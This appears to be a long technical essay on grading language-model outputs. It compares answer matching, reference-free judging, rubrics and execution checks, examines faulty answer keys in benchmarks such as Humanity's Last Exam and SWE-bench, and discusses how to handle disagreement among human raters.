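Answer matching needn't cost more than multiple choice. Evaluating 17 models cost no more in total with DeepSeek V3 as the matcher, and less with Llama-4 Scout. Most of the money goes on generating responses, and every model wrote longer ones when given options. Models tended to solve the problem first and then, if their answer wasn't listed, try again or go through the options one by one. On the entropy question, Gemma-3 27B calculated 2.88 J/K, which wasn't an option, and chose 3.2 as the closest. If the free-form responses already exist, though, grading them with a string-matching program is still cheaper than using any language model.

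### Why matching is usually easier than verifying

A grader that compares a response with a reference answer has to recognize paraphrases and convert units. Without a reference, it has to determine whether the response is true, which on a hard question can take as much knowledge as answering it.

Chandak and colleagues make the argument more precise by comparing ideal solvers for each task. Suppose a question has one correct answer, paraphrases aside. Anyone who can produce that answer can verify a response by checking whether the two match, so verifying is no harder than generating and matching combined. It might be much easier, since checking a finished solution can take less work than finding one. But the models they tested were about as accurate at verifying as at generating on both MMLU-Pro and MATH. With a reference, the evaluator only has to check whether the response matches it, without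 working out independently whether the response is correct.

The advantage shifts to judging without a reference when many answers are correct and each is easy to check. Suppose the task is to give a graph (a set of points joined by lines) that has ten points and contains a cycle, or closed loop. About 12 million structurally different graphs qualify, and the key shows one of them. A verifier only has to follow the lines until it finds a loop. A matcher has to work out whether the response is the key's graph with its points relabeled, which is a harder computation, and even a perfect matcher would reject nearly every correct answer. "Give an odd number" is a simpler case, where a verifier only has to check the last digit but a matcher with a key of "7" would reject every other odd number.

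### What happens with more than one correct answer

The near-human agreement on ordinary-language answers applies to a selected set of questions. A language model first screened MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions and removed those that seemed unanswerable without the answer options, which left 5,500. The researchers sampled 800 of these, and both graders considered only 493 specific enough and limited to one correct answer. The filtering removed well over half of the benchmark, especially in law, psychology and history. Chandak and colleagues say that their results don't cover questions with several correct answers, and that answer matching doesn't suit tasks such as translation and summarization.

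If all the correct answers can be listed, the evaluator can check a response against the list. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses a prompt that passes a response only if every item it names is a correct answer. The evaluator agreed with a human annotator 99.3% of the time on such questions. This method would work for naming European cities but not for giving advice. In the study by Chae and colleagues, the two human graders reached a kappa of 0.88 with each other on the fire-safety questions, compared with about 0.74 for the evaluator.

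Evidence is mixed on whether a single reference helps in judging open-ended work. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested 11 open models as judges with and without a reference. Average agreement between pairs of judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4% with a reference, though some of the added agreement may be on mistakes that the shared reference caused. The judges' average accuracy was 81.4% with one reference and 82.3% with five, so extra references added little.

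*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that a reference could make an evaluator worse at finding errors in news summaries. The study measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. An evaluator given only a correct reference summary scored 0.552, no better than the 0.565 it scored with neither the reference nor the original article. When the evaluator had the article, adding the reference removed 82% of the precision the article had provided.

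The two findings are compatible. A good reference shows what a strong response looks like, which helps in choosing between two responses. But it is a poor record of the facts, because an accurate summary may include details that the reference leaves out.

### Judging without a reference

A reference-free judge needs either the knowledge to answer the question or some other evidence to check the response against. Krumdick and colleagues tested the first condition on 1,200 responses to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Three analysts graded each response with a human-written solution in front of them, and a response with any error counted as wrong. GPT-4o then picked the correct response from pairs that contained one correct and one incorrect. Its kappa with the analysts depended on the reference and on whether GPT-4o had answered the question correctly itself:

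| Reference in the prompt | All questions | GPT-4o had answered correctly | GPT-4o had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Human-written answer | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o's overall score rose when it used its own answer as the reference, but only because this helped on questions it could already solve. On the others, agreement was close to chance. An overall figure doesn't show this problem if the evaluator can answer most of the benchmark, and the failures occur on the hardest questions, which are the most useful for distinguishing strong models.

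The paper also reports that Qwen 2.5 7B, a much weaker model, graded single responses better with human references than GPT-4o did with its own, with a kappa of 0.63 against 0.52. On pairs, GPT-4o did better, with 0.64 against 0.56, so a good reference does not always make up for a weak evaluator.

A model can write the references if people check them. When GPT-4o wrote the answers and people kept only the correct ones, agreement was 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human-written references, and the difference was not statistically significant. Checking answers is likely to take less time than writing them, because experts took about an hour to create each finance question.

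Current models can answer many questions that GPT-4o couldn't, so they should need references less often. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on language teaching, offers some support. Across the judge models, a plain prompt without a reference did about as well as one with a reference, and both did better than a prompt that combined a reference with step-by-step reasoning. The best single result, a kappa of 0.746 with human scores, came from DeepSeek V3.2 with a reference. The comparison covered only 48 tasks, so small differences between prompts are weak evidence.

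But a more capable judge can't make up for missing evidence. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answers that the three passages it retrieved don't give the cost. An evaluator given only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When it was also given the passages, it identified a range of $100 to $300 per square foot in the first one.

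On a larger set of claims, three evaluators had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source text and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive evaluator cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but even the worst evaluator with the source beat the best one without it. In one test, the most relevant 11% of the source was enough to find 98% of the errors found with the full source.

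Web search can supply evidence when there is no source text. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5 graded its own answers to a set of ambiguous questions and estimated its accuracy at 0.81 from memory and 0.64 with search. A word-overlap score against reference answers gave 0.63. The last two figures are encouragingly close, but this doesn't show that the search-based judge marked the right answers as correct.

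Judging without a reference is even less reliable when the evaluator has to give a score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts and found that scores varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale. Most responses look good on their own, so asking a yes-or-no question or comparing responses is usually more informative.

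### When a reference seems to make the evaluator worse

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six evaluators, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on plans for using software tools. For each plan, a model received a request and a list of tools and wrote the sequence of calls it would make. The evaluators scored the plan on its choice of tools, arguments, order of calls and coverage of the request. The researchers compared these scores with those of a program that checked the plan against a verified sequence.

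Without the verified sequence, the evaluators' alignment with the program on hard requests ranged only from 78% to 80%, averaged over the five models that wrote plans. Using a larger evaluator helped little, and the average of all six evaluators did no better than the best one.

Giving the evaluators the verified sequence of calls helped two of the open models but lowered average alignment by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini. GPT-5.4's alignment fell on easy requests for all five models that wrote plans, but rose on hard requests for four of them. Verma and colleagues think GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave too much weight to the order of the calls and penalized plans that would have worked just as well.

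The scoring scale may explain part of the drop. Evaluators could give only 0, 0.5 or 1, while the program could give fractions. Suppose four of five calls are in the right position, so the program gives 0.8 for order. Alignment is one minus the difference between the two scores:

- An evaluator that notices the misplaced call and gives 0.5 has an alignment of 1 − |0.8 − 0.5| = 0.7.
- An evaluator that misses it and gives 1 has an alignment of 1 − |0.8 − 1| = 0.8.

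A reference that helped an evaluator notice small errors could therefore lower its measured alignment.

A control experiment also casts doubt on the fixation account. On one model's plans for hard requests, Gemini's alignment was 78.9% with either the correct sequence or one from an unrelated request, and 84.6% with no sequence. If Gemini had been comparing each plan closely with the unrelated sequence, it would have rejected nearly every plan and its alignment would have fallen much further. It seems more likely that having any reference made it stricter. These results are a good reason to test a reference before relying on it, but they don't show that references generally mislead strong models.

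### Rubric grading

A rubric is a list of required points and penalized errors, like the one suggested for the fire-safety questions, and it suits summaries as well as advice. A person has to write the criteria, or check them if a model writes them, because a missing or misguided criterion will affect every grade.

Rubrics can make LLM evaluators agree much more closely with people. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), DeepSeek V3 compared pairs of responses that experts had also compared. Adding a checklist to the prompt raised its agreement with the experts from a kappa of 0.61 to 0.68 on summaries. On content generation, having it grade every criterion before giving an overall verdict raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.79.

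The gain isn't guaranteed. Verma and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for a separate score on each aspect of a plan with a free-form prompt. With one evaluator and one plan-writing model, the structured prompt improved alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With a second pair, it raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. The structured prompt still mattered more than step-by-step reasoning, which changed alignment by at most 0.3 points.

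Newer evaluators can apply a rubric about as consistently as people do. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that serve groups, had GPT-5.6-sol and three annotators check 180 responses. The evaluator agreed with the majority of annotators on 89.3% of individual criteria, and pairs of annotators agreed on 89.8%. On criteria that deduct points, the evaluator's only errors were unwarranted deductions. Its average score was therefore too low, but it ranked the three systems in the same order as every annotator did.

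Criteria that call for fine distinctions are harder to judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested evaluators on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners. The best of one group of evaluators gave exactly the right score 29.8% of the time, compared with 51.4% for a human rater.

Combining evaluators doesn't fix this. In the comparison, the median score of three LLM judges was never more accurate than the best single judge, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. On 92 health-related judgments that another grading model got wrong, the three repeated its answer 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

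### Checking by execution

If a response is code, a program can run it on test inputs. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, and a simulated office system can show whether an agent booked the right room. These checks accept any solution that works, even if it differs from the reference. They require a safe place to run the response and a precise definition of success.

Graders that run code against tests make errors because of flaws in the tests. They will falsely accept a sorting function that drops duplicates if no test list contains duplicates. They may also reject a working program if a test requires one particular error message. Adding tests helps catch faulty programs but can also reject more working ones.

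The scoring program in *AgentJudgeBench* compares a plan with a stored sequence without making the tool calls. When a person checked 120 hard cases, the program's scores agreed with the person's 92.7% of the time overall but only 82.5% of the time on arguments, partly because the program penalized extra arguments that the tools allow. Running the calls would show whether those arguments changed the result.

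Programs can also check whether a response follows simple instructions, such as a word limit. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its responses after feedback, then used a program to measure the share of instructions it followed. With feedback from an evaluator that couldn't see the instructions, the share fell from 84% to 70%. The share was 87% when the model was told to revise without feedback, and 90% when it was given a list of the instructions it had broken.

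### Which procedure to use

These procedures can also be used in sequence. String matching mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, so a benchmark can count every match as correct and send only the remaining responses to a language model. This costs less than having the model grade every response, and the model can still accept correct paraphrases.

| If the task has... | Use | What it needs | Main error to check for |
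|---|---|---|---|
| An exact format or value | String or symbolic matching | A correct key and answers in a predictable form | Rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form |
| One correct answer that can be worded many ways | Answer matching | A correct reference | Rejecting correct answers missing from the key |
| A short list of correct answers | Answer matching against the whole list | A complete list | Rejecting answers missing from the list |
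| A source text but no key | Reference-free judging with the source | The relevant passages | Missing errors when a passage is absent |
| Many good answers with requirements that can be stated | Rubric grading | Criteria written and checked in advance | Consistent strictness or leniency |
| A result that a program can test | Execution | Thorough tests and a safe place to run them | Accepting faulty work that the tests don't cover |
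| None of these | Reference-free judging, with people checking a sample | An evaluator that can answer the questions itself | Accepting plausible wrong answers |

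## When the reference answer is wrong, outdated or incomplete

Answer matching and string matching both treat the reference answer as correct. If it isn't, a model can lose points for being right. Recent audits of prominent benchmarks have found faulty answer keys or tests in roughly 15% to 40% of items, enough to obscure the differences between leading models.

### How faulty keys arise

Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced wrong labels to three causes: rules that assign labels mechanically, errors copied from older datasets, and ambiguous items with no single defensible answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of models' reasoning in physics, includes an example of the third. A question on metal fatigue requires an assumption about the maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes 10 million, but 1 million is an equally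 standard choice, and a model that picks it loses the point however well it reasons.

Answer keys also go out of date. In 2021 the answer to "How many countries belong to NATO?" was 30. Finland and Sweden have joined since then, so a grader that follows a 2021 key will mark the correct answer, 32, as wrong.

Coding benchmarks use tests in place of a reference answer. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks built from bug reports and developers' fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. A working solution that uses any other name fails. Another task describes one bug, but its tests also cover two others because the original developer fixed all three at once.

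Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys. *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, all of which leading models had failed. Reviewers didn't have to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, 30 of them with wrong keys, and that the screening models can answer 90% of the other 970. The models fail 97 of the sound questions. They are also marked wrong on nearly all of the 30 with wrong keys, since a correct answer doesn't match the key. About 127 questions survive, and 24% of those have wrong keys, up from 3% of the submissions.

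### What wrong keys do to a score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and 50 wrong keys, and a perfect model answers every question correctly. An evaluator that follows the key faithfully rejects 50 of the answers, so the model scores 95%. If the evaluator overrides half of the wrong keys because it knows better, the model scores 97.5%. With w as the share of keys that are wrong and o as the share of those that the evaluator overrides,

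score of a perfect model = 1 − w × (1 − o)

The benchmark determines w, but o depends on the evaluator's knowledge. Switching evaluators can therefore change the score even if the model's answers stay the same.

Wrong keys can also reward wrong answers. Suppose a second model gets 930 of the 950 sound questions right. On the 50 faulty ones, it gives the true answer 20 times and the key's wrong answer 30 times, perhaps because it saw the key in training. Its true accuracy is 95%. If the evaluator overrides a typical half of the faulty keys, or all of them, the scores are:

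| Wrong keys overridden | Perfect model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| Half | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| All | 100.0% | 95.0% |

With faithful matching, the second model beats the perfect one. Something similar happened on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` parameter that wasn't explicitly specified in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

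### Whether evaluators follow a wrong key

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how evaluators behave when the reference answer conflicts with the model's own knowledge. The study took questions from four datasets and replaced each reference answer with a wrong one. A random swap used another answer of the same type. For example, the reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* changed from the tiger Shere Khan to the actor Bing Russell. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5.

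The researchers also generated one response that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. Thirteen evaluators graded both responses against each reference. The researchers counted an evaluator as correct if it accepted the response that matched the reference in its prompt and rejected the other, even when that reference was false.

The largest drops came on SciQ, a set of science questions. The last column below shows how often an evaluator accepted a true answer that contradicted a plausible wrong key:

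| Evaluator | Accuracy with the original key | Accuracy with a random wrong key | True answers accepted against a plausible wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 3.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 36.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 59.2% |

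The last column is an estimate of o, the override rate. On the benchmark with 50 wrong keys, the perfect model would score about 95.2% with GPT-5 as the evaluator and 98.0% with Qwen-2.5-72B, if both evaluators graded the items with correct keys perfectly.

With random swaps, GPT-4o rejected 86% of the responses that matched the wrong key and 85.5% of the true ones. Its 49.8% came from rejecting almost everything, not from grading by the truth half the time. Its grades were therefore useless whether judged against the key or the truth.

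The failures seem to come from a conflict between the reference answer and the evaluator's own knowledge. Accuracy barely dropped when the replacement was the evaluator's own mistaken answer. It also dropped more for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. Deferring to the reference answer on fast-changing facts is sensible if the answer is newer than the evaluator's training data, but reference answers for these facts are also the most likely to be out of date.

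Prompting helped GPT-4o only partly. An instruction to rely solely on the reference cut its loss on SciQ's random swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the loss to 66.2 points, because the reasoning led GPT-4o to correct the reference answer. With plausible swaps, the same request reduced the loss from 22.0 points to 17.8.

Lee and colleagues' evidence supports the conclusion that many evaluators from 2024 and 2025 had a serious fault, but that at least one was largely free of it. Their broader conclusion, that the problem is a fundamental limitation of LLM evaluators, is hard to reconcile with their results for GPT-5, which never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets with either kind of swap. Larger models weren't reliably better, but the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B lost 14 points on SciQ's random swaps, where the ordinary version lost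 49. The researchers tried the alternative prompts only on GPT-4o. Anyone choosing an evaluator can test for the fault by swapping a few dozen reference answers.

### When to follow the key and when to override it

An evaluator is right to follow the reference answer when that answer defines what is correct, as it does for questions about a fictional world or a company's refund policy, and when the question is about events after the evaluator's training. Phan and colleagues apply this rule to every question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with a grading prompt that instructs the evaluator not to argue for any answer other than the reference.

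For ordinary factual questions, letting the evaluator override the answer key improves the grades only if the evaluator is more reliable than the key. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong and the evaluator answers 90% of questions correctly, with its mistakes unrelated to the key's. If it always used its own answers, it would correct a wrong key on 4.5% of questions and replace a correct key with a wrong answer on 9.5%. If it answered 98% of questions correctly, those figures would be 4.9% and 1.9%.

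The case for following the answer key is therefore stronger on difficult benchmarks, even though their keys tend to contain more errors. In early 2026, the best reported model score on a corrected version of HLE was only 48%.

Even a very knowledgeable evaluator shouldn't silently override reference answers in a published score, because readers can't tell which items it changed. It can grade by the reference answers and separately flag any that look wrong, so that people can check them. For filtering training data, the safest course is to discard any item on which the evaluator and the reference answer disagree.

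### What audits have found

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro too, and withdrew the recommendation. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gave the final count in June. *HEART-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models make decisions that suit a described character, included a check of its own answer key.

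| Benchmark and auditor | Items checked | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | At least six engineers reviewed each task | 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or description |
| SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI | 731 public tasks, of which an automated filter flagged 286 for review | AI agents investigated and a researcher decided; separately, five engineers reviewed each task | 27.4% of the 731 broken by the first method, 34.1% by the second |
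| HLE, Phan and colleagues | A sample of 200 questions | Experts reviewed the answers | Experts disagreed with 15.4% |
| HLE biology, chemistry and health, Phan and colleagues | A separate sample of 200 | Experts reviewed the answers | About 18% disputed, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough |
| HLE physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 text-only questions with exact answers | Close review of each question | 16 reference answers incorrect or physically impossible |
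| FrontierMath, Epoch AI | The full set of 350 problems | AI-assisted review, then human review | 42% had errors: 135 problems corrected and 12 removed |
| HEART-Bench, *HEART-Bench* | 176 items | Three experts answered with the key hidden, and a fourth settled disagreements | No keys changed |

These rates aren't directly comparable. The 59.4% applies to tasks that o3 struggled with, which are the most likely to have flawed tests. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark if all the unaudited tasks are sound. The figures for SWE-bench Pro are also minimums, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed. The two HLE figures, 18% and 25%, come from the same reviews and differ only in how many experts must object.

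Tests can also be too lenient. OpenAI's engineers most often chose leniency as the main fault for 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark, audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that its tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, according to VentureBeat. At those rates, a model that truly solves 80% of tasks would score 62.5% and one that solves 60% would score 49%, so the gap between them would shrink from 20 points to 13.5.

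A study that looks at only one kind of error can easily mislead. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had software maintainers review AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, but only those that had passed the tests. It counted patches that failed as unacceptable, reasoning that people had already screened out tests that reject valid fixes. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported 49 tasks with such tests.

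In the most extensive repair so far, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) revised HLE using two independent teams of experts, help from AI models and a final round of expert decisions. They confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions, revised 1,143 (46%) and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, so not all of the 46% had wrong keys. One question with a wrong key concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another decides how much of it to accept. If the two models are identical, the acceptance rate is in theory exactly 1, but the key gave a rate below 1 because of small rounding differences between hardware operations.

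On the text-only questions, the corrections raised the scores of seven models by 8 to 12 points, and no two models swapped places. On the items with a revised question or answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%, which moved it from third place to first. Some of the gain could be circular, because AI models helped propose the corrections and may make the same mistakes as the models being tested.

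### Repairing a key

The first step is to collect disagreements between the answer key and the responses of many models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Manual review then found two wrong keys in a high-school exam with 25 such questions. Land used item response theory, which estimates each test-taker's ability and how success on each item depends on it. An item that strong models fail and weak ones pass is suspicious. Of the items his method flagged, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

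Flagging will still miss a wrong reference answer if the models make the same mistake as the person who wrote it. The review should therefore also cover a random sample of unflagged items, including some that every model appeared to get right.

Adjudicators then decide which answers are acceptable. They should first answer the question themselves with the reference answer hidden, as the experts did for *HEART-Bench*. They can then see the reference and the models' answers, unlabeled and in random order, because an adjudicator who knows that an answer is the reference or came from a favored model may judge it more leniently. Explanations can also sway adjudicators, so it's best to withhold the models' reasoning until each has recorded a first verdict.

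Researchers should decide in advance how to settle disagreements. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), on identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, required two of three adjudicators to agree. It also suggests repeating the review without highlighting to check whether the highlighting influenced the verdicts.

If the key is wrong, the correct answer replaces it. If the key is incomplete, as with "mitochondria" in the biology example, the new answer is accepted alongside the old one. Questions that remain ambiguous should be reworded or removed, and those that nobody can settle belong in a separate set that doesn't count toward the score.

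Finally, every model needs to be regraded with the same version of the key. The stored responses are enough if only the key changed, but the models have to answer again if the question changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports an error in the statement of a public problem. Several models had answered the problem correctly as written, but those answers are weak evidence of how they would do on the corrected version.

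The effect of regrading on rankings varies. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that corrections to an image benchmark changed rankings only slightly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between the old and new orders. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation for systems that turn questions into database queries. Rankings are most at risk of changing when the leading systems are within a point of each other.

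### Why reviewing one model's failures biases the result

A developer whose model scores badly has a strong incentive to check its failures for wrong reference answers. Even if each correction is justified, the corrections can make the comparison with other models less fair.

Suppose models A and B are equally good. On the benchmark with 50 wrong keys, each correctly answers 855 of the 950 questions whose keys are right. On the other 50, each gives the true answer 40 times and the key's wrong answer 10 times, independently of the other model. Both have a true accuracy of 89.5% and a measured accuracy of 86.5%. Reviewers who check only A's failures will find the 40 wrong keys that lowered its score but miss the 10 that raised it.

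| Review | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| A's failures only, regrading A | 90.5% | 86.5% |
| A's failures only, regrading both | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| All 50 wrong keys, regrading both | 89.5% | 89.5% |

Regrading both models only reduces A's false lead from 4 percentage points to 1.6. On the 40 corrected items, B gains credit for 32 answers and loses credit for the 8 that had matched the wrong key. A still has undeserved credit on all 10 uncorrected items, compared with two for B. Checking both models' failures would find 48 of the 50 wrong keys and miss only the two where both models gave the key's wrong answer.

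The undeserved points can be substantial. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, correcting the labels turned 26% of a model's errors into successes and 13% of its successes into errors. At those rates, a model that started at 60% would gain 10.4 points and lose 7.8, for a corrected score of 62.6%. Reviewing only its failures would miss the loss and give a score of 70.4%.

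## Building a human gold standard when raters reasonably disagree

Adjudicators who repair an answer key can often look up the correct answer, but for helpfulness or toxicity, researchers have to build the standard from raters' judgments. Raters often disagree, and how an evaluation handles their disagreement affects which evaluators look good.

### Why raters disagree

Some disagreements are mistakes. A rater who accepts "ribosomes" on the biology item has forgotten some biology or clicked the wrong button. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who review software get tired. Other raters do too, and they make more mistakes when they are tired.

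Other disagreements come from different readings of the instructions, as with the two raters who split over "chloroplasts". *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little context to tell what the speaker meant, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". Clearer instructions can remove many of these disagreements.

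Raters who hold the same view can also give different labels when they are forced to choose one. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gives an example in which one person asks "Hey. Everything ok?" and another replies "I'm just mad at my agent". A rater may see a good case for labeling the reply as either a yes or a no. Plank calls plausible differences between labels "human label variation" and excludes errors from it. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the two views can't both hold.

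Mistakes seem to account for only a minority of disagreements between raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

Researchers can tell errors from legitimate variation by asking raters to defend their labels. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labeled whether one sentence follows from another, explained each label, and later judged whether the explanations held up, including their own. A label counts as an error if the annotator who gave it rejects it on review. This catches slips but not false beliefs, since a rater who thinks that bacteria lack ribosomes will also defend a label based on that belief on review.

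### What a majority vote discards

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice of collecting three to five ratings per item and combining them into one before publishing the data. Suppose five raters judge whether two comments are toxic. All five say No to the first comment, but only three say No to the second. A majority vote labels both comments No. An evaluator that says Yes to the second comment then gets the same penalty as one that says Yes to the first, even though two of the five raters agreed with it.

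The majority vote also depends partly on which raters are drawn. If 35% of a large pool of raters would say Yes to a comment, three raters drawn at random will produce a Yes majority 28% of the time, five raters 24%, and eleven raters still 15%. An evaluator that sides with most of the pool will therefore often be marked wrong on comments like this one.

The choice of labels can change a study's main result. *VeeReview* (2026) tests a tool that checks whether proposed code changes come with matching verification, and compares changes written by AI agents with changes written by people. The agents' changes had matching verification 2 percentage points more often than people's under one set of human labels, but 19 points less often under another. The tool missed its preregistered target of 80% agreement with the raters, but the raters disagreed with each other so much that the result is weak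 evidence about the tool's accuracy.

### One adjudicated label, or the whole spread

The case for a single label is strongest when a fact settles the question. If 30% of raters believe that bacteria lack ribosomes, a standard that preserves their view will reward an evaluator for sharing a false belief. An adjudicator can check a textbook and correct the error. A single label also lets researchers report an ordinary accuracy score, and it suits the many decisions that have only two outcomes, such as whether to send an answer to a customer.

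When the disagreements are mostly carelessness, statistics can do part of the adjudicator's work. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) describes rating models that estimate each rater's sensitivity (the share of true Yes items the rater marks Yes) and specificity (the share of true No items the rater marks No). Suppose one rater has 95% for both and two others have 60%. The careful rater says No to an item, and the other two say Yes. If half of all items are truly Yes, the two possibilities have these weights:

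- truly Yes: 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.018
- truly No: 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.152

The probability of a true Yes is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.152), or about 11%, so the model labels the item No even though most raters said Yes. But the calculation assumes that every item has one true label. If both ratings are defensible, the model will treat a rater with an unusual but reasonable reading as a bad rater.

Plank accepts a single label for questions such as "Does this image contain a bird?" but argues that it often makes no sense for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. On those questions, an adjudicator adds one more opinion, which overrides the others. Some researchers instead drop items with low agreement. Plank objects that this wastes data, and it also leaves only the easy cases in the test. She urges researchers to publish every annotator's labels, at least for part of a dataset, along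 with details such as how long each rating took. She concedes that separating errors from legitimate variation is still an unsolved problem, which is the main weakness of keeping every label.

The two approaches are compatible if researchers keep the individual ratings. They can then compute a majority label or send split items to an adjudicator later, which they can't do if they stored only a single label for each item. Researchers should adjudicate when a fact decides the answer and report the spread of ratings when the criterion is a matter of judgment. Even a full set of individual ratings can be misleading if each rater had to pick one option.

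### Recording every reasonable rating

The framework in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* starts with each rater's response set, meaning all the answers the rater considers reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, the set is only Yes, only No, or both.

Next, the framework describes how raters turn a response set into a forced choice. A rater with only one reasonable option picks it, but a rater who finds both reasonable has to break the tie somehow. In the paper's example, 20% of raters find only Yes reasonable, 50% only No, and 30% both, and the undecided raters split evenly:

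| Reasonable options | Share of raters | Forced to choose, pick Yes | Forced to choose, pick No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Yes | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Only No | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **35%** | **65%** |

When raters must choose one answer, 35% choose Yes, but 50% find Yes reasonable (20% who accept only Yes plus 30% who are undecided) and 80% find No reasonable. The last two figures total 130% because the undecided raters count toward both.

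The third step is to combine the ratings for each item. A majority vote gives No. Keeping the forced-choice spread gives 35% Yes and 65% No, while keeping the response sets gives 50% for Yes and 80% for No. One can also apply a cutoff to the response sets. For instance, accepting any option that at least 40% of raters find reasonable makes both Yes and No acceptable here.

The researchers put the evaluator through the same process, asking each model to rate every item ten times, in both forced-choice and response-set formats, to estimate how much its ratings varied. They then compared the evaluator's response-set shares with the human ones. For each item, they squared the difference for each option and added the squares, then averaged these sums over all items, so a perfect match scores 0.

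Finally, whoever uses the evaluator decides how to handle contested items. Suppose a platform wants to remove any comment that at least 40% of raters could reasonably call toxic. One comment is at 50% based on the response sets, so the platform removes it. If it used the forced-choice figure of 35%, it would leave the comment up. Another platform could apply a 70% cutoff to the same data.

### Why forced-choice data can't recover the missing views

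All four groups of raters below produce exactly the same forced-choice result:

| Only Yes | Only No | Both | Undecided raters who pick Yes | Forced-choice Yes | Find Yes reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 65% | 0% | none to split | 35% | 35% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | half | 35% | 50% |
| 0% | 30% | 70% | half | 35% | 70% |
| 35% | 0% | 65% | none | 35% | 100% |

A million more forced-choice ratings would measure the 35% very precisely but would not show which row is true. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model, the response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if raters have as many options as there are possible response sets. A yes-or-no question has two options but three possible response sets, so forced choices are not enough to recover them.

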